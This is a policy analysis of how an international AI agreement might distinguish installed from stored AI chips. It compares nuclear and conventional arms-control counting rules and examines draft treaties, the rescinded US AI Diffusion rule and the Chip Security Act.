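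Inspectors could still count Iran's installed centrifuges because they kept visiting the enrichment plants under Iran's older obligations. Almost 22,000 were installed when military attacks destroyed or disabled them all in June 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). That was about three and a half times the deal's 6,100, and many were more powerful models. But there was no comparable figure for Iran's total inventory, including any centrifuges it had made and not installed. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of both production and the current inventory, and that it would not be possible to restore that knowledge. The IAEA (2026) noted that its governing board was still asking for reports on centrifuge inventories in November 2025.

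An inspector can recount installed machines in a single visit because each has a known place, but counting stored machines depends on an unbroken record. If that record has a gap, an inspector who finds 10,000 centrifuges in a hall can't tell whether Iran has 2,000 more in a tunnel. Chips are smaller and far more numerous, so a gap in their record would probably be harder to repair.

### Which comes closest to networked chips?

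| | START I: mobile missiles | European treaty: tanks, per alliance | Iran deal: IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on equipment in use | Part of the 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers | 16,500 | 5,060 |
| Limit on stored equipment | 250 missiles and 110 launchers | 20,000 in total, stored and active | No number, but all in one monitored hall |
| What counted as in use | A missile on its launcher | Any tank outside a storage site | A machine installed in a permitted cascade |
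| Rule for spares or repairs | Two missiles of each type per mobile base | Up to ten tanks per site out for repair without notice | One stored machine for each confirmed failure |
| What happened | New START dropped the cap | Russia withdrew in 2023 | Inspectors lost the inventory after 2021 |

The Iran deal is the closest precedent for AI chips. A centrifuge, like an AI accelerator, achieves little unless it is connected to many similar machines. Both need a building with power and a network, made of pipes for centrifuges and cables for chips. Both also fail often enough that operators need a steady supply of replacements. Tanks and missiles are less like chips, because a tank can fight without being connected to others and a missile stays in its launcher until it is fired.

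The same-type rule would matter even more for chips, because each new generation is much faster than the last. An operator who replaced failed H100s with the latest chips would gain computing power with every repair. But manufacturers stop making old models, so operators would need to keep spares in storage, or the parties would have to count computing capacity instead of chips.

The main objection to the comparison is scale. Iran's 5,060 centrifuges were in one plant under one government, whereas the 20.2 million leading AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate are spread over many companies and buildings. If only 1% of those chips failed in a year, inspectors following the Natanz procedure would have to confirm more than 550 failures a day. Operators would have to wait for each confirmation before making the repair, which would be unacceptable for a commercial data center.

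The politics also differ, because the centrifuge limits applied only to Iran, which accepted them in exchange for sanctions relief. Two rivals limiting each other's chips would each have to admit inspectors to their own data centers, which is closer to the bargain between NATO and Warsaw Pact countries.

The European treaty's methods would also work better for large numbers. It covered up to 40,000 tanks in 22 countries without anyone having to certify each breakdown, because it treated equipment as active by default and gave every storage site a small repair allowance. Applying this to chips would mean combining two rules. The first, from the Iran deal, is that a machine counts once it is connected, whether or not it is running. The second, from the European treaty, is that an unconnected machine also counts unless its owner puts it in a declared store. The second rule would be expensive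 for companies that keep servers in ordinary warehouses while they wait for power, so they would have good reason to oppose it.

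## Is an AI chip more like a missile or a launcher?

The Iran deal limited one kind of machine. New START dealt with both missiles and the launchers that hold them, and its larger limit covered launchers but not missiles. Anyone who applies the treaty's two limits to AI chips has to decide whether a chip is more like a missile or a launcher, because chips in a warehouse would be limited only if they are treated like launchers.

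If an AI chip is like a missile, the natural candidate for the launcher is a powered slot, a place in a data center with the electricity, cooling and network connection to run a chip. New START's limit of 700 would then cap filled slots, and its limit of 800 would cap all slots, filled or empty. Boxed chips would be like missiles in storage. Their owner could have any number, but would have to declare them and keep them at listed sites.

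The launcher reading treats the chip as the launcher. A chip counts toward the larger ceiling whether it is running or in storage, and toward the smaller one only while it is in a slot. Empty slots don't count. The missile would then have to be software, such as the model a chip runs, but counting software would be pointless because an operator can copy it freely and load it quickly. In practice, this reading makes a chip more like a bomber, which has no separate launcher.

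### One inventory, two totals

Suppose a country has 100,000 powered slots, each of which can hold one chip. It has 90,000 chips in those slots and 30,000 more in boxes, all of the same model.

| | Chip as missile | Chip as launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | 90,000 chips | 90,000 chips |
| Larger total | 100,000 slots | 120,000 chips |
| Outside the larger total | 30,000 boxed chips | 10,000 empty slots |
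| Larger total after buying 50,000 more boxed chips | 100,000 | 170,000 |
| Larger total after building 50,000 more slots | 150,000 | 120,000 |

Both readings give the same installed figure, so a negotiator who looked only at that number would not notice the disagreement. As the bottom two rows show, the country can fill warehouses with chips under the missile reading, or build empty data halls under the launcher reading, without using up any of its allowance.

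In a short crisis, the country could add only as many chips as it has empty slots or boxed chips, whichever is fewer. Here that is 10,000, which is also the gap between installed and total on the missile reading. The gap on the launcher reading is 30,000, three times what the country could add in a short crisis, because 20,000 of the boxed chips have no slots. But with time to build more slots, the country could use all 30,000.

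The American nuclear arsenal had a similar mismatch. The U.S. Department of State (2019) listed 607 missiles in deployed launchers, 507 missiles elsewhere, and 734 launchers as of 1 March 2019. Adding 66 bombers to the launchers gives 800. If the treaty had counted missiles instead of launchers, the total would have been 1,180.

Most of those extra missiles could not have been loaded quickly. The 2019 figures list 268 non-deployed Minuteman missiles, but the Air Force kept only 50 empty silos "warm", enough for fewer than one in five of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*.

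START I had avoided choosing between missiles and launchers by counting each deployed land-based missile "and its associated launcher" as one unit, according to the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department. An empty silo still counted as full. In the example, that rule would give 100,000 installed chips, 10,000 of which don't exist. The rule would be tolerable where nearly every slot is full, but quite unfair to an operator whose new hall is waiting for its servers.

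### Whether a chip needs its slot

A missile in a warehouse and a chip in a box are both idle, but the missile needs a launcher made for its type, and that launcher has few other uses.

A powered slot is much less specialized. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need 10 megawatts. At that rate, a server with eight H100s needs about 8 kilowatts including cooling, roughly what a few electric ovens draw. An office or a university laboratory could supply that. The 30,000 boxed chips in the example would fill 3,750 such servers, which their owner could scatter across a country without building a data hall. Rack-sized machines such as the GB200 NVL72 are harder to scatter because each needs far more power and cooling in one place.

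Whether scattered servers matter depends on what the agreement is for. One server with eight H100s, running at its rated speed, would take about four years to reach the training threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. For a limit on large training runs, a chip outside a big cluster is therefore close to a missile without a launcher. But eight chips are enough to run many trained models. If the aim is to limit how much AI a country can use, for cyberattacks or anything else, the missile comparison understates what a chip can do outside a big cluster, because it is useful nearly anywhere.

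The same flexibility makes slots hard to define. A data hall can hold ordinary servers as well as AI servers, so a ceiling on slots might restrict a bank's data center that has never housed an accelerator. The parties could apply the ceiling only to halls above a certain size or power density, but they would then need another rule for small servers in halls below that threshold.

Counting slots also doesn't limit how much computing capacity they hold. If the country's 90,000 chips were H100s and it replaced them with chips 2.3 times as fast, the number of filled slots would stay the same, but installed capacity would rise to 207,000 H100-equivalents, provided its halls could power and cool the new chips. A limit on slots would therefore also need a limit on computing capacity, much as New START's launcher limit needed one on warheads.

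### The scarcer of the two

Capping launchers made sense for missiles partly because silos and submarines take years to build. A limit on the item that takes longer to build holds even if a country has plenty of the other. With chips, which item takes longer depends on the country.

For a company that can order as many chips as it can afford, the hall may well be the bottleneck. A hall also outlasts several generations of chips, so empty slots keep their value better than boxed chips. These points favor comparing the chip to a missile rather than a launcher.

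A country cut off by export controls has the opposite problem. It may be able to build halls and power stations with its own companies, but it cannot easily build a substitute for TSMC or ASML. Slots are then easier to get than chips, and every chip it obtains matters, whether installed or stored. A ceiling on slots would restrict what the country could build itself and leave chips, its scarcest input, unlimited.

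In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compares advanced chips to uranium for accounting purposes, rather than to missiles or launchers. The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium largely because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must declare the amounts and locations of their nuclear material, whether it is in a reactor or in storage. Baker notes that the supply chain for advanced chips is highly concentrated, whereas uranium sources and nuclear facilities are relatively spread out.

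The comparison with uranium supports counting every chip, but it doesn't by itself support capping the total. The IAEA's accounts exist to show that nobody has diverted material to weapons, and a country can hold a large declared stock for its power stations. Uranium-style accounts could therefore work whether chips are treated like missiles or like launchers, but treating them like launchers would add a ceiling.

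### What an outsider can see

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that diverted chips are harder to notice than diverted nuclear material, which is radioactive and can be detected at borders. Baker notes that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

Large groups of slots are easier to notice because they need buildings, chillers and heavy power lines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes power accounting, in which inspectors compare a data center's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw. In the example, 90,000 chips at about one kilowatt each should draw roughly 90 megawatts when busy. A reading near 100 megawatts would suggest that someone had filled the empty slots, although a heavier workload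 could explain part of the difference. The 30,000 boxed chips draw no power, so they would not affect the reading.

A large data hall is fairly similar to a silo in visibility, as a boxed chip is to a stored missile. An outsider could roughly estimate the number of chip slots in large halls but would have almost no basis for estimating a country's total stock of chips. This is probably the best argument for treating a chip as a missile rather than a launcher, though it weakens as the halls get smaller.

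Treating AI chips like missiles would still require detailed records of the boxed chips. New START's database identified each stored missile individually, usually by factory serial number, according to the Congressional Research Service. Listing items by site also makes lying riskier. Baker observes that one inspection can disprove a false figure for a single base, whereas disproving a false national total would require knowledge of many bases. A government that declared 30,000 boxed chips at six named warehouses would take a similar risk at each warehouse.

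### Repair and the bomber rule

New START counted a missile as deployed if it was in its launcher. It classified bombers under repair by location instead, counting them as non-deployed if they were at a repair or production facility.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that the bomber rule applied only to repair facilities that were outside an air base and that the government had declared as such. Mechanics could take an engine apart in a hangar at the base without changing any count, and a bomber visiting another airfield kept its status. START I was stricter and treated every nuclear-equipped bomber except test aircraft as deployed, even during repairs.

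The exception covered about a fifth of the American bomber fleet in March 2019. Of the 66 bombers, 17 were non-deployed. Four of these were test aircraft, and the other 13 were at repair or production facilities.

Chip repairs look more like bomber repairs. Suppose that in one month 100 eight-chip servers each develop a fault in one chip. Technicians remove all 100 servers, repair 80 at a bench beside the hall, and send 20 to the manufacturer. Under a containment test, 800 chips stop counting as installed, although 700 of them still work, and the owner has to record another change when each one goes back. Under a location test, moving a server to the bench doesn't change its chips' status, so only the 160 chips that leave the building change status.

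The containment test was practical for missile crews because they handled only a few hundred missiles and seldom moved them. In a large data center, chips would change category every day, and most of these changes would not matter to the other parties. Inspectors could also check a location rule without opening servers, by counting the chips that enter and leave a building.

The location test would count spare servers on a shelf inside the hall as installed, so an operator at the ceiling would have to keep them elsewhere or run fewer chips. The containment test would leave those spares out, and its count would more closely match the number of chips that can compute at a given moment.

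It also allows a kind of cheating that containment does not. An airworthy bomber at a repair plant counted as non-deployed, and by the same logic a working cluster in a building labeled as a repair center would too. The risk was small for bombers because there were only 66 and they are hard to hide. For chips, the parties would need to forbid large powered clusters at repair sites or count the chips in them as installed.

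Scher and colleagues also rely on location, but for a different reason. Their draft would gather the vast majority of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they are switched off. They consider this the only feasible option short of destroying the stockpiles, because the security mechanisms in today's chips are too limited. If future chips had hardware that allowed remote control, their location might matter less.

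### Choosing what to count

Treating chips like missiles is good for preventing a sudden jump in large-scale training. It limits the sites where thousands of chips can work together, which are the part outsiders can see, and lets companies store chips while they wait for power. It does little about a country that buys chips for years and builds data centers later, or one that runs its chips in small servers.

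Treating chips like launchers is the better way to limit how much computing a country could ever bring into use. It also suits a country that can build data halls more easily than it can get chips. But it requires a reliable record of every chip from the factory onward, the kind of record the IAEA lost for Iran's centrifuges. It would also count a company's ordinary stock of uninstalled chips against the country's allowance.

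Negotiators could also combine the two approaches by counting chips and slots separately. START I capped spare mobile missiles and spare mobile launchers separately, since a crew needed one of each to make an extra weapon. Even before agreeing on any ceiling, the country in the example could declare 90,000 filled slots, 100,000 slots in all and 120,000 chips. The other parties could then work out the total whether chips were treated as missiles or as launchers, and see that existing empty slots could hold only 10,000 of the 30,000 boxed chips.

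## Do existing proposals and rules for AI chips separate installed from stored ones?

None of the four main proposals and rules for AI chips sets separate limits for installed and stored chips. Two are draft treaties by researchers, one is a US export rule that the government has since rescinded, and one is a bill that Congress has not passed. All four count or track chips rather than powered slots, and most apply to a chip whether or not it is plugged in. The export rule came closest to a separate category for stored chips, because it made an exception for warehouses.

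If a cloud company owned 2,000 H100s and kept them all in crates in a rented warehouse while it waited for a power connection, its obligations would differ a good deal from one proposal or rule to the next.

### A covered cluster can be a stack of crates

The agreement drafted in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require governments to gather every "covered chip cluster" into facilities declared to an international technical body. Crated chips count as a cluster, even though they aren't wired together, if their combined computing capacity or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The reason given in the notes on the definition is that monitoring should cover any large enough set of chips that "could be configured" to train or run AI.

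The 2,000 crated H100s are therefore a covered cluster, 125 times the threshold. The government would have 120 days to declare the warehouse or move the crates to a declared site. The company could keep ownership of the chips, but it couldn't split them into 125 lots of 16, because the draft forbids breaking up a cluster to avoid the rule. An appendix suggests that governments could buy chips outright, so the company might also be able to sell them. The appendix also suggests offering cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored buildings.

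The appendix doesn't quite match the main text on timing. Under its schedule, authorities are expected to find clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, but they have two years to finish finding those between 16 and 100. An owner of 40 boxed chips could therefore breach the 120-day deadline long before authorities looked for them.

Every 90 days, the government would update a register of each cluster's location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections. The register has no entry for whether a chip is running. The draft also doesn't require anyone to state that a chip is in storage, though a reader might guess this if the chip has no listed connections.

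The draft has no category for spares either, so chips on an operator's shelf would count the same as those installed in racks. Broken and surplus chips would also count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, and owners could not salvage parts from them without permission. New START treated disused launchers similarly.

This rule is not very burdensome, because the draft sets no ceiling on the number of chips in declared facilities. An operator can keep a spare without giving up a running chip and only has to list it in the register. The limits apply to training runs and to chips outside inspection, so there is little reason to sort the inspected chips into installed and stored. If the parties later added a ceiling on holdings, the same rule would become much more burdensome, since every dead chip awaiting a destruction certificate would take the place of a working one.

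The difference between storage and installation would matter to the company mainly when it moved stored chips. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, except in emergencies involving safety or security, and the technical body would have to approve the transfer. The draft doesn't define "transfer". Carrying a spare from a shelf to a rack in the same building presumably isn't one. Trucking 2,000 H100s from the warehouse to a new data hall almost certainly is, and returning a faulty server to its manufacturer probably is too.

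One provision deals directly with chips that are switched off. If the technical body decides that inspectors can't reliably tell what a cluster is doing, the owner must power it down, and inspectors or other approved means must keep confirming that it is off. The chips remain on the register and under inspection.

The draft would also require a government to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Crated chips count as a covered cluster, so a country could not lawfully withdraw and keep a stock of working chips in storage.

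### "Until they are installed"

The draft's article on chip production does use the word "installed". Monitors would track every new chip from the factory "until they are installed in declared CCCs" (covered clusters). The draft never defines the word, and its definition of a cluster makes it harder to interpret, because new chips join a covered cluster when they arrive at a declared warehouse, where few people would call them installed. The draft could mean that production monitoring ends at the warehouse and the rules for declared facilities take over, or that it continues until the chips are racked. In both cases, the company's 2,000 H100s would be monitored in some way.

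The draft lets anyone keep a set of chips outside declared facilities if the set is below the threshold. But if monitors must follow every new chip until it is installed in a declared cluster, a university laboratory that bought a single eight-chip server would be monitored indefinitely. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and defining "installed" would be one way to fix it.

The same article would let the governing council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips factories make each year. The stated aim is to allow for replacements and modest growth while preventing stockpiles that would shorten a break-out. This is the draft's only measure aimed at the size of a reserve, which it limits only indirectly. If the parties had 10 million chips that lasted four years, they would need 2.5 million replacements a year. If the chips turned out to last five years, they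 would need only 2 million, and a production limit of 2.5 million would leave 500,000 extra chips a year to run or store.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a closely related text. Its production article has the same phrase about installation but doesn't provide for limits on production. A new international agency would run the system, and a transfer could proceed once the agency had a chance to observe it. Under this version, a government could build up as large a declared store as the factories could supply.

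The commentary on that article treats chip factories as a greater danger than chips. A country might join, build a supply chain and then withdraw, and its factories would keep producing for years, while its existing chips would soon be out of date. That ranking is reasonable over a decade, but in the first months after a withdrawal, a warehouse full of stored chips would matter more than a factory. The commentary also mentions banning new AI chips if nobody could monitor production. Such a ban would make stored chips more valuable, because they would be the only replacements left.

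### The export rule's "installed base"

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used the word "installed" with numbers attached in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted most buyers based in 18 partner economies, such as Japan and Taiwan. It kept existing restrictions on China and other countries of concern, and set quotas for buyers elsewhere. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

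The Bureau set the quotas in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 15,824, so the main figures convert as follows:

| Limit | Total processing performance | H100-equivalents, about |
|---|---|---|
| Each country, 2025 to 2027, for buyers without special status | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Each company with national validated status, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
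| The same company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's country and company quotas counted shipments of chips, although the Bureau called them "installed base" allocations. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that exports and re-exports would count against each country's allocation, and it describes a public table of the capacity licensed so far. The rule listed "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale" as reasons a chip stopped counting, but not storage. "Installed base" had roughly its commercial meaning, the equipment that customers have bought and still own.

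If the company's warehouse had been in a country with a quota, its 2,000 H100s would have been too many for the small-order exception. Under an ordinary license, they would have used up 4% of the country's allocation through 2027, even while in storage.

Counting this way suited the Bureau's purpose. The Bureau set the company quotas about one generation behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A company with no more than 320,000 H100-equivalents in a country can't build a larger cluster there, however many are in storage. An exporting government can also see a shipment much more easily than what a foreign buyer does with the chips afterward.

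A failed chip left the American count, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues it would remain in the count until officials certified its destruction. The American approach is easier on operators, but it gives an owner at the limit a reason to describe a repairable chip as beyond repair.

### Shares of what a company owns

The rule treated large American and allied cloud companies differently. A company with "universal" validated status could build data centers in most of the world without a separate license for each shipment. But it could "transfer or install" no more than 25% of its total computing power outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

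The Bureau defined the total as the computing power that the company and its affiliates owned, and did not require the chips to be running. Read literally, the rule let a company increase the number of chips it could run abroad by storing more at home. For example, an American company that owned a million H100-equivalents could have placed 70,000 of them in Brazil. If it then bought 200,000 more and left them in crates in Texas, its total would have risen to 1.2 million and its allowance for Brazil to 84,000.

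The 7% limit applied to chips a company would "transfer or install", so it covered boxed chips as well as installed ones. A crate of chips shipped to a warehouse in Brazil would have counted toward the limit on arrival. If the limit had covered only installation, a company could have shipped any number of chips and installed them later.

### The warehouse exception

The rule did create something like a storage category for chips still on their way to a customer. It let private companies outside China and the other countries of concern receive advanced chips without a license if the final purpose was to develop, produce or store them, including in a warehouse. These shipments did not count toward the country quotas. The exporter had to be able to account for the number of chips entering and leaving each facility and update its records at least every six months. The Bureau explained the exception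 as a way to limit the rule's effect on supply chains.

This resembled New START's rules for stored missiles but was looser, because companies kept their own records and no foreign government had a right to see them.

The exception would probably not have helped the cloud company with 2,000 H100s. It excluded chips whose final use was training AI models or anything else unrelated to making or storing chips, and the company meant to run its chips as soon as it had power. A distributor holding the same crates could have qualified. The rule distinguished stored chips by who held them and why, not by whether they had power. This distinction is easier to write into a license than to check, because a distributor's crate looks the same as a cloud company's.

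### Validated data centers

The universal and national statuses grew out of the data-center validated end-user program, which the Bureau adopted by regulation in October 2024. The program let approved data centers abroad receive chips without a new license each time if they met certain security conditions. The January 2025 rule split the program in two and added the numerical limits, but those changes lapsed with the rule.

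The chips' owner had to apply for the status, and if another company operated them, both companies needed it. A company with universal status also had to give 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data center. The Bureau's public summary gives an explicitly incomplete list of requirements, covering ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and personnel. The list doesn't include a requirement for owners to report installed and stored chips separately.

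Later American thinking still seems to count chips by ownership. A news report reposted on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry forum, described a draft export rule whose conditions would tighten as the number of chips grew. The strictest would apply to more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips "owned by one company, in one country". A company that owned that many in one country would exceed the threshold even if half of them were in storage.

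### The Chip Security Act and a chip that can't answer

The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal smuggling. It would require some way to check whether exported AI chips have gone where they shouldn't, but it wouldn't limit how many chips anyone holds. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill. The chip bill had not become law by 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering new restrictions.

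The wording has changed between versions. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a text from July 2025, lists three main ways to check on chips and lets the Commerce Department approve others. They would work very differently on a chip without power:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site would work, because an auditor can open a crate and read a serial number.
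- Periodic certifications by an American company that it can account for all its chips would also work, at least on paper. But the company must show continuous control "and operation" of the chips, an awkward requirement for chips that nobody is operating.
- Location checks by "ping", in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, would not work, because the chip needs power and a network connection to reply.

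Officials couldn't tell from a missing reply whether a chip was in its approved warehouse, awaiting repair or being smuggled. If they treated every missing reply as suspicious, the cloud company would have to explain 2,000 false alarms. But if they ignored missing replies, a smuggler could avoid detection by leaving the chips unplugged until they reached a buyer willing to run them offline. Ping checks therefore need to be combined with an inventory wherever owners keep chips in storage.

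The March 2026 version doesn't guarantee that combination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the mechanisms are alternatives and the Commerce Department would choose among them. If the department chose pings alone, the check would miss boxed chips. It would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement.

People also disagree about whether pings are practical for chips that do have power. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

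Where a stored chip is, and when it moved, would also matter. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August 2025 required a location mechanism before a chip was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already in a foreign warehouse would therefore need one only before their owner next re-exported or transferred them, and chips that never left the United States would not need one. An amendment that the committee published in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) begins with a study of ways to verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted or accessed". The word "accessed" extends the bill to misuse of running chips, which does not apply to chips in storage.

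Rehman, a blogger without legal training, also objects that the bill describes audits as "periodic", not random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. This objection is especially strong for stored chips. Someone hiding a running cluster would have to dismantle it before the auditors came, but an owner who had sold 2,000 crated H100s could borrow as many for the day, and only a check of serial numbers would reveal the substitution.

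## What would make an AI chip count as installed?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses the word "installed" without defining it. A definition could depend on what the chip is mounted in, what powers it, which other chips it can communicate with, or which building it is in. A chip in a busy cluster would count as installed under any of these definitions, but the choice matters for chips in a warehoused rack, a spare server on a shelf, or a finished cluster still waiting for its power connection.

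One way to compare the definitions is by how quickly an owner could start using an uncounted chip. If a technician could get it running in ten minutes, a limit on installed chips would restrain very little.

### Mounted in a server or rack

The simplest draft definition is: *a chip is installed when it is fixed inside a server or rack.*

Operators rarely handle bare chips. Nvidia supplies H100s for large clusters on boards of eight, and a server maker fits each board into a server. In the newer GB200 and GB300 NVL72 machines, each tray is a small server with four accelerators and its own processors. One rack holds eighteen of these trays, along with trays of switches that link all 72 accelerators.

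The best argument for this test is that anyone can check the result by opening the cabinet, and switching the machine off doesn't change it. The test is also the closest equivalent to New START's rule for missiles, which depended only on whether a missile was in its launcher.

But a server, unlike a silo, can be moved with its chips inside, and factories now deliver some racks fully assembled. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal Amazon emails, seen by Business Insider, about finished GB300 racks stored in warehouses because some of the company's sites lack the power to run them. Every chip in those racks is mounted, so the test would separate assembled machines from loose parts, which isn't the distinction the parties need.

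An owner could also evade this definition easily. Removing one board from an eight-chip server takes eight chips out of the count, and putting the board back is ordinary repair work. The parties could require the rack to be in its final position, which would exclude racks stored in a warehouse, but the definition would then depend mostly on location.

### Connected to live power

A chip can't compute without electricity, so the second draft definition is: *a chip is installed when its server is connected to a live supply that can run every chip connected to it at once.*

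This definition comes closest to counting the chips that could be working now. It also resembles how some companies describe their capacity. CoreWeave, which rents out AI clusters, separates "active" power, which is ready for chips, from contracted power in its *2025 Annual Report*. At the end of 2025, it had 43 data centers with more than 850 megawatts of active power, a little over a quarter of the about 3,100 megawatts it had under contract.

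Under the draft wording, a server that is switched off but still has a live electricity supply counts as installed. That supply reaches the rack through the hall's transformers and then a circuit breaker. The server usually draws a little power for a small management computer that lets staff restart it remotely. If the definition instead required a chip to be drawing power for work, an operator could remove a whole cluster from the count with one command and restore it with another.

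The easiest way for an owner to keep a row of racks from counting as installed is to open the breaker, which cuts their power until someone closes it. The parties could address this by ignoring any switch that the owner controls, so that a rack would still count if only an open breaker separated it from a power supply.

An owner might instead want chips to count as installed, for example if the agreement limited stored chips. The owner could do that cheaply by plugging a hundred racks into a power supply big enough for ten. The draft definition therefore requires a power supply that can run every connected chip at once.

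An NVL72 rack draws more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Without coolant it can't do sustained work even if it has power, so a definition of "installed" that included cooling would be more accurate. But the owner could then keep a rack out of the count by shutting off its coolant beforehand. The Iran deal avoided this problem by counting idle centrifuges, and a chip agreement could do the same by counting racks whether or not their coolant was flowing. A hall with no cooling pipes is different, because someone would have to build them before the racks could do sustained work.

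### Joined to a large enough network

For large training runs, the dangerous property of a chip is its connection to many others. The draft definition here is: *a chip is installed when cables join it to a group of more than 16 H100-equivalents whose servers can exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second.*

Both numbers come from Scher and colleagues, who chose 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that.

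A large cluster has one network inside each rack and another between racks. CoreWeave lists Nvidia equipment that provides 800 gigabits per second between racks, or 32 times the draft's threshold. The links inside an NVL72 rack are several times faster.

The right group size depends on which training run the parties want to prevent and how long that run should take the largest uncounted group. Under the draft's limit of 16, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take that group about two years. If one year were long enough, the limit could be 32. If the parties worried only about runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a one-year minimum would allow a limit of about 3,200, and most small clusters could go uncounted.

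An operator could avoid having its chips counted as installed by splitting its network. With the limit at 16 chips, an operator with 1,000 eight-chip H100 servers could cable them together in pairs and run all 8,000 chips without any of them counting. Joining the pairs into a cluster again would take a lot of cabling. But if the operator left the cables in place and split the network only in the switches' software, it could reconnect the servers in seconds. The definition should therefore depend on how the chips are cabled, regardless of the software settings.

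That choice has the odd result of counting an NVL72 rack as installed while it is still in a crate, because the cables joining its 72 chips are in place when it leaves the factory. Still, it isn't absurd to treat such a rack as a small cluster. Scher and colleagues list the GB200 version as a covered cluster by itself. Each of its accelerators is at least twice as fast as an H100, so once one rack had power and cooling, it could pass their training threshold in less than three months at rated speed.

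The definition also needs a limit on how far a network extends. CoreWeave connects its data centers in North America and Europe with its own fiber-optic network, and offers customers connections to it at 10, 100 or 400 gigabits per second. Read literally, the draft definition would treat nearly every chip the company runs as one group, along with any customer's server connected at 100 or 400 gigabits per second. Yet if 10,000 chips shared a 400-gigabit connection, each would have only 0.04 gigabits per second. A threshold for each chip would therefore describe the connection better than a threshold for the whole link.

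Separate groups of chips can still pose a risk when the connections between them are slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that distributed training, in which distant groups of chips work on one model, could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. It suggests restricting the data that can pass in and out of each group. Its example is 128 chips with fast links among themselves and an outside connection just good enough to deliver text to users. That connection could not carry training updates, which are much larger.

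Whether those 128 chips should count as installed depends on the compute threshold. At rated speed, 128 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by themselves in about three months, but 10<sup>26</sup> would take 25 years. Restricting their outside connection would therefore be useful under the higher threshold but nearly pointless under the lower one.

### Inside a declared data hall

The last draft definition leaves the machine aside: *a chip is installed when it is inside a data hall that its government has declared to the other parties.*

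This definition would be the least trouble for operators, since repairs inside the building wouldn't change the count. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for such buildings. For example, inspectors might have to be able to reach each one within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and governments would try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. They concede the separation may not be worth the inconvenience, because many data centers now mix the two.

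The serious flaw in this definition is that chips in a secret cluster would not count as installed, because the cluster isn't in a declared hall. A government that broke the agreement would then have a lower count than one that kept it. The definition therefore works only alongside a ban on running large groups of chips outside declared halls. The draft by Scher and colleagues has such a ban.

An operator could also avoid the count by choosing a convenient boundary for the declared hall. If the hall ended at an inner wall, servers kept in the next room would not count, even though they were within easy reach of their slots. The parties would do better to declare whole buildings. They would also have to decide when a building site becomes a data hall, much as the parties to New START had to decide when a new silo began to count.

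### The same chips under four tests

Operators keep hot spares, which are powered and connected in the cluster, ready to take over from a failed chip, and cold spares, which sit on a shelf. The table shows how the four draft definitions apply to both kinds of spare and to the other doubtful cases, on the assumption that the cluster is in a declared hall and the stand-alone server is in an office.

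| Case | Mounted | Live power | Network above 16 | Declared hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete 72-chip rack in a warehouse | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same rack in place, before the hall has power | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Powered but idle chip in a cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hot spare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cold spare server on a shelf in the hall | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stand-alone server with eight H100s | Yes | Yes | No | No |
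| Cluster server switched off for a day | Yes | Yes, if its supply stays live | Yes | Yes |
| Loose chip in transit | No | No | No | No |

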